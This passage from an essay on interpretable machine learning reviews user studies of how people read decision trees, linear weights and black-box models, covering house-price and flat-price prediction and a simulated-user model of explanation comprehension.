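People had the most trouble naming the most important feature when they saw the decision tree. In the housing study, 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 chose the size above ground and 20 chose the house's official grade. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the grade. According to Bell and colleagues, many people picked the feature at the top of the tree or one near the bottom. This is a mistake because a feature's position doesn't always reflect its importance. The fever-and-cough tree, for example, tests fever first but treats the two symptoms identically.

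The black box had an advantage in this comparison. Every participant saw how important each feature was to the model overall, even those who had the black box without SHAP. People with the black box could therefore read the top feature off the screen, whereas people with a tree also had a diagram that seemed to suggest a different answer. The result shows that a short list of important features can be easier to use than a full model, but not that people understood how the random forest worked.

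Bell and colleagues also suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. Black boxes had their clearest lead in accuracy in housing, measured as the share of correct predictions among the 25% of houses a model rated most likely to be expensive. XGBoost scored 0.85 and the best transparent model 0.78. But the black box participants saw was the random forest, which also scored 0.78.

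### Catching a clear model's mistakes

Knowing how a model works should be most useful when the model makes a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw the same predictions from a black box.

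People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it than those with the black box. The researchers think the extra information may have overloaded them.

These results may differ from the pneumonia example, where a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern, because people used the models differently. The doctors and researchers in the pneumonia project inspected the model itself before anyone used it. The participants in the flat experiments judged one prediction after another, and studying the weights may have distracted them from the odd features of a flat. A hospital could therefore benefit from having specialists review a transparent model in advance, even if showing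 a busy doctor its formula beside every prediction did not help.

### Reasoning with weights and rules

How well people understand a model may depend on the form of its explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared linear weights with decision-tree rules as simplified explanations of a neural network that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible.

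They first asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting the network's output. With weights, some students multiplied each feature's value by its weight and added the results, usually skipping the small ones. Others ignored the exact weights and considered only whether each value was high or low and which way it pushed the prediction. With rules, students followed the path down the tree. When the tree was hidden, some forgot a feature or compared a value with the wrong cut-off.

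The researchers then built a computer model of such a user, which forgets things, makes errors and chooses a strategy by weighing its likely success against the time it takes. For someone adding up weighted features, the strength of the evidence is

$$e = \frac{|w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n|}{|w_1x_1| + \dots + |w_nx_n|}$$

where *w*₁ is the first feature's weight and *x*₁ is its value. The chance of choosing the answer that the total supports is 1/(1 + exp(−*ke*)), where *k* rises with effort and falls with mental noise. If one wine's features contribute +5 and +4, they agree completely and *e* is 1. If they contribute +5 and −4, *e* is 1/9. With *k* set to 3, the simulated user chooses the supported answer 95% of the time for the first wine but only 58% of the time for the second.

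A simulated user who ignores the exact weights starts by giving every feature a weight of +1 or −1, then adjusts these after seeing the network's answers. These starting weights resemble the equal-weight models that Dawes found to predict well. This suggests that many readers of a linear model may learn little more from it than the direction of each effect.

In a larger study with 340 participants, weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. People did worse when they had to recall rules than when they could read them. They also found it harder to say which change to a feature would reverse a prediction than to make the prediction. The computer model reproduced most of these results and matched people's answers better than simpler models, such as an ordinary decision tree.

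Developers might use such a simulated user to discard confusing explanations before recruiting people, as others have tried to do with language models as graders. But Rawshan and colleagues measured how well people predicted a network's output. In the think-aloud study, they also replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to limit the influence of prior knowledge. An experienced mushroom picker who saw the real labels might reject an easy-to-follow rule because it contradicted what she knew.
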